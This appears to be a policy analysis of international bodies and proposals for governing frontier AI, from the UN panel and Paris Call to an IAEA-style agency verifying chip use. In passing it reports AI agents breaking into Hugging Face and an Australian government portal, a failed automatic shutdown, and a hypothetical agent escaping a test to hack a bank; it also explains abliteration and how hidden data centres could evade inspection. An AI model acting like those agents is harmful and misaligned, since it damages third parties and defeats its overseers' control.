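| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | A yearly report and shorter briefs | First thematic brief, 21 September 2026 |
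| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Discussion and a summary by the chairs | First meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026, the next for New York in 2027 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | AI safety institutes or similar offices, from nine countries and the EU at the start | Joint tests and shared methods | Paris Call signatories gave it a possible role in November 2026 |
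| G7 Hiroshima reporting process | Companies that volunteer | Published answers to a common questionnaire | Japan and France renewed their support in April 2026 |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Private exchanges | Announced in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November |

International bodies can provide scientific assessments of AI. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. A UN panel does similar work with a wider mandate from governments. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must exclude military uses of AI, so it can't assess some of the systems that rival governments fear most.

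A shared assessment could reduce disagreement among executives and governments about how dangerous a race is. But the scientists can't study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A yearly report is also slow for a market that changes this quickly, so the shorter briefs are more useful.

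International bodies can help make safety tests comparable across countries. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, world leaders agreed to create a network of AI safety institutes. According to the UK government, members were to share information about what models can do and where they fail, and to monitor safety incidents. In their first joint exercise, later that year, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's open models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Such differences may also explain why OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute got conflicting results when they tested GPT-6 Astra.

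The network can work only as well as its members. The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Most frontier developers are American, so the institute closest to them is one of the worst funded for the task. The US government can also keep American models away from foreign testers, as it did with the British institute until autumn 2026.

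Countries without a large institute can draw on another country's expertise. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both countries' ministers agreed to explore closer work between their institutes on testing and the risks of advanced systems. This is a modest step, but it could help Norway judge a developer's safety report without building its own testing laboratory.

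**Common reporting.** In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since 2025 the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected companies' accounts of how they follow the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Every company gets the same questions, so readers can compare the answers. But the OECD doesn't inspect the companies, so readers can't easily tell whether the answers are true.

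The process still has political support. On 1 April 2026 the leaders of Japan and France agreed to promote international AI governance in line with it, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). The questionnaire would be more useful if outside auditors checked a few answers each year.

Senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping a few days later, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

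Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if US officials knew what had happened. A channel for such messages therefore depends on national laws that make developers monitor their agents and report incidents quickly.

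Messages between governments also don't prove that either side is keeping its promises. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. A promise to slow down the training of AI models would have the same weakness unless each side could inspect whether the other was keeping it.

### The Paris Call

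On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting resulted in the Paris Call, a declaration that anyone can still join. The first official list of those who had joined, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, has nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation.

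OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are on neither, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Call thus covers two of the five large American frontier developers and none of the Chinese ones.

Signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could be the most useful part for outsiders, who now have to compare reports written in different ways. But the signatories don't specify who decides which results are sensitive, and a developer would be tempted to classify its worst results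 that way.

The framework has no agreed level of risk at which a developer must stop. Stanciuc notes this gap and reports CeSIA's complaint that the declaration is too weak. The complaint is fair, because two companies could keep their commitments and still accept different levels of risk, as they can under the EU's code.

On accountability, developers promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The promise is only as demanding as each country's standards. Developers already have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, so the promise adds little there. Britain has no frontier AI law, so developers there may have no standards to comply with.

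Developers will also support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate" and in keeping with their existing arrangements. Under this wording, Anthropic could probably withhold another model from the UK institute before release, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.1. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. That could eventually help someone in Norway sue a developer in California, though the signatories haven't agreed which country's courts would hear the case.

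The firmest promise is that developers will build fail-safe mechanisms to stop their models, including during training and internal use. Many safety rules begin only at release, but this promise also covers the period when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It addresses a known weakness too, since an automatic shutdown had failed in September.

The promise would be stronger if it required companies to test the switch and specified when they must use it. A switch that works in a demonstration can fail in an emergency, and a company with a good switch can be slow to use it. The duty covers only models the developer controls, not copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. For those copies, signatories only acknowledge the danger of abliteration, which alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

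The language on alerts is the weakest. Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They haven't set a deadline, named a contact point or defined a serious incident. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal in June, but the company didn't tell Australia until September. Signing this text beforehand would not have required it to report sooner. Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers, who should get confidential channels for raising concerns without retaliation.

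Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. If they do, common test results become more important, because each government will have to judge foreign models that went through a different procedure.

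### The September statement

Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of Finland and Norway had started a broader appeal. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the EU. Germany, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the first to sign.

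The leaders want developers' AI systems to undergo mandatory testing before release, and they want developers to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to help poorer countries get scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

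The statement goes further on testing than the Paris Call does, perhaps because no company had to sign it. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding, specifies no thresholds and doesn't create an agency. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the US to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. He is right that governments needn't wait for a treaty to investigate hacking. But enforcing existing laws would do little to reassure Washington that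 Chinese developers were also slowing down, or Beijing that American developers were.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when its leaders meet in Manchester. The meeting is on 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The idea dates from September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

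*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should benefit from AI. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

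Few governments would openly oppose these aims, so they are a good starting point for talks, but agreement on them is a poor measure of success. The Associated Press reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia were also at Buckingham Palace in early December when a British charity published ten similar principles. Negotiators will find it harder to agree on a deadline for reporting incidents, or on which test results should delay a release.

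The G20's big advantage over the Paris Call is that both the United States and China belong to it. But the G20 decides by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report, quotes an unnamed senior figure who expects Britain to need something like a "coalition of the willing". It also suggests that Burnham will probably avoid a substantial move in Miami and start private talks instead.

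International coordination has succeeded before in finance. In 2009, after the banking crisis, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial rules. The board can't force countries to adopt the agreed standards, but its members turned many of them into national law. This took years, even though the crisis had already cost every member a great deal of money.

Timing is the plan's main weakness. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until November 2027 to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Yet his government puts international agreement ahead of a British AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. If the talks fail, Britain will have lost a year and still have no law. It could draft one during the talks, which would also give other governments a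 text to copy.

### An agency that inspects

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared his proposed international body for overseeing AI development to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they aren't diverting material to weapons.

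Belfield describes what an AI version might do. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would check that national systems met a common standard and help countries share the benefits of AI. Belfield would build the agency in stages. First, safety institutes would test models together and agree on safeguards at international summits. The agency would then monitor whether countries followed those safeguards. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

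Inspectors would mainly look at chips and data centres, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Few companies can supply the equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in producing advanced chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

In one possible inspection system, manufacturers would give every advanced chip an identity number, owners would register where it is, and inspectors could ask to see chips chosen at random. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and moved 10,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

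Inspectors also need to know how the chips are being used. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends chips a mathematical challenge at random times. A chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company keeps its data and methods secret. Data centre owners would also file usage reports, which inspectors could compare with what they found on site.

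None of this would detect chips that nobody registered. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need about 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. A site with 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days but would need 140 megawatts, which is much harder to hide from satellites and electricity companies. If better training methods cut the necessary calculations to a tenth, the smaller site could also finish in 29 days.

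### Where the nuclear comparison holds

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Mostly, while few companies can make them |
| Evidence left behind | Radioactive particles that inspectors can find years later | Heat and power use during training, and records that the owner can delete | Weakly |
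| Copying | Each new bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model | No |
| Peaceful use | Most reactor fuel can't be used directly in a bomb | The same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model | Weakly |
| Countries to inspect first | Those without nuclear weapons | Those with the most advanced AI | No |
| Reward for joining | Help with nuclear energy | Access to chips | Yes, for countries that can't make their own |

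The political difference is the most serious. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full IAEA inspections but exempts the five it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect almost every country except the United States and China. The same five countries can veto action in the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA refers the most serious breaches.

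Arms control between rivals is a closer model. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. The treaty shows that rivals can open secret sites to each other without sharing how their weapons work. But such arrangements are fragile, as Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

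Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared facilities in Iraq but missed a large nuclear weapons programme hidden elsewhere, partly in other buildings at the same complex. The agency later got wider powers to visit undeclared sites. An AI agency would need similar powers from the start, because a country that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to do so in a data centre it had registered.

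Inspectors can also find a breach and fail to stop it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found evidence that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The case went to the Security Council, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Belfield proposes linking inspections to trade. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would put strong pressure on countries that depend on imports. It would have less effect on China, which is developing its own chips and already faces most of these restrictions under American export controls. The United States would therefore have to offer China a better incentive to comply.

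Counting chips can verify only some of the limits that a slowdown agreement might set. A company can make a trained model much more useful with better software or further training on problem-solving, and it can use the model to speed up its own research. These steps take less computing power than the original training run and look like ordinary business. An agency could therefore verify a cap on the largest training runs far more easily than a ban on using AI to improve AI. To verify the ban, it would probably need people inside the companies with the same access that embedded evaluators are now trying to get.

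Belfield also says his plan depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. If developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites, or need far fewer chips, the case for inspecting large data centres weakens.

Governments could start with a framework convention, in which countries accept general duties first and negotiate detailed rules later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues that some risks cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its own citizens from them without other countries' help. Countries took this approach to protecting the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. However, the chemicals had affordable substitutes, and no country expected to gain a military advantage by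 making more of them.

### Three tests of a forum

An international body can slow the AI race only if it includes those building the most advanced AI, can get the information it needs to check compliance, and can impose consequences for violations.

| Forum | Does it include those who hold the frontier? | Can it see what it needs? | Does anything follow from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Experts from many countries, but not the companies or governments as parties | Mostly published research | No |
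| Network of institutes | The US, but not China | Models that developers and their governments allow it to test | No |
| Hiroshima reporting | Several leading American developers | Only what companies write | Bad publicity |
| UN dialogue | All governments, but companies have no vote | No | No |
| US–China channel | Both leading countries | What each government tells the other | Whatever the other side decides to do |
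| Paris Call | OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, Meta, the US or China | What signatories disclose | Bad publicity |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Yes, if the G20 agrees | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| International AI Agency (proposed) | Only if the US and China join | Yes for large data centres, less so for what happens inside companies | Loss of access to chips, in Belfield's version |

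The number of countries that sign an agreement is a poor guide to whether it meets the first test. The US and China both backed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, when a Chinese vice-minister sat with Western leaders, as BusinessLIVE (2023) reported. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China but not the US or Britain, signed a declaration in Paris, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). An agreement between two governments could do more to slow the race than either declaration, if each government could check that the other was complying.

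The tests also conflict with one another. The US and China are more likely to join a forum that demands little access and has no penalties. A small group of willing countries can agree on stricter rules, but those rules then apply where there is the least frontier development. The group still has some influence if developers want to sell in its markets. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada could require the same safety tests and the same incident report for every model on their markets, and one shared set of requirements would be cheaper for an American company to meet than four different sets.

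The nine Paris signatories could apply the same method to alerts without waiting for the United States or China. Each could make it an offence to hide a serious incident from a government whose systems an AI agent had entered. Norwegian law would then require OpenAI to warn Norway of such an incident, and a Norwegian court could impose a penalty, which the declaration does not provide for.
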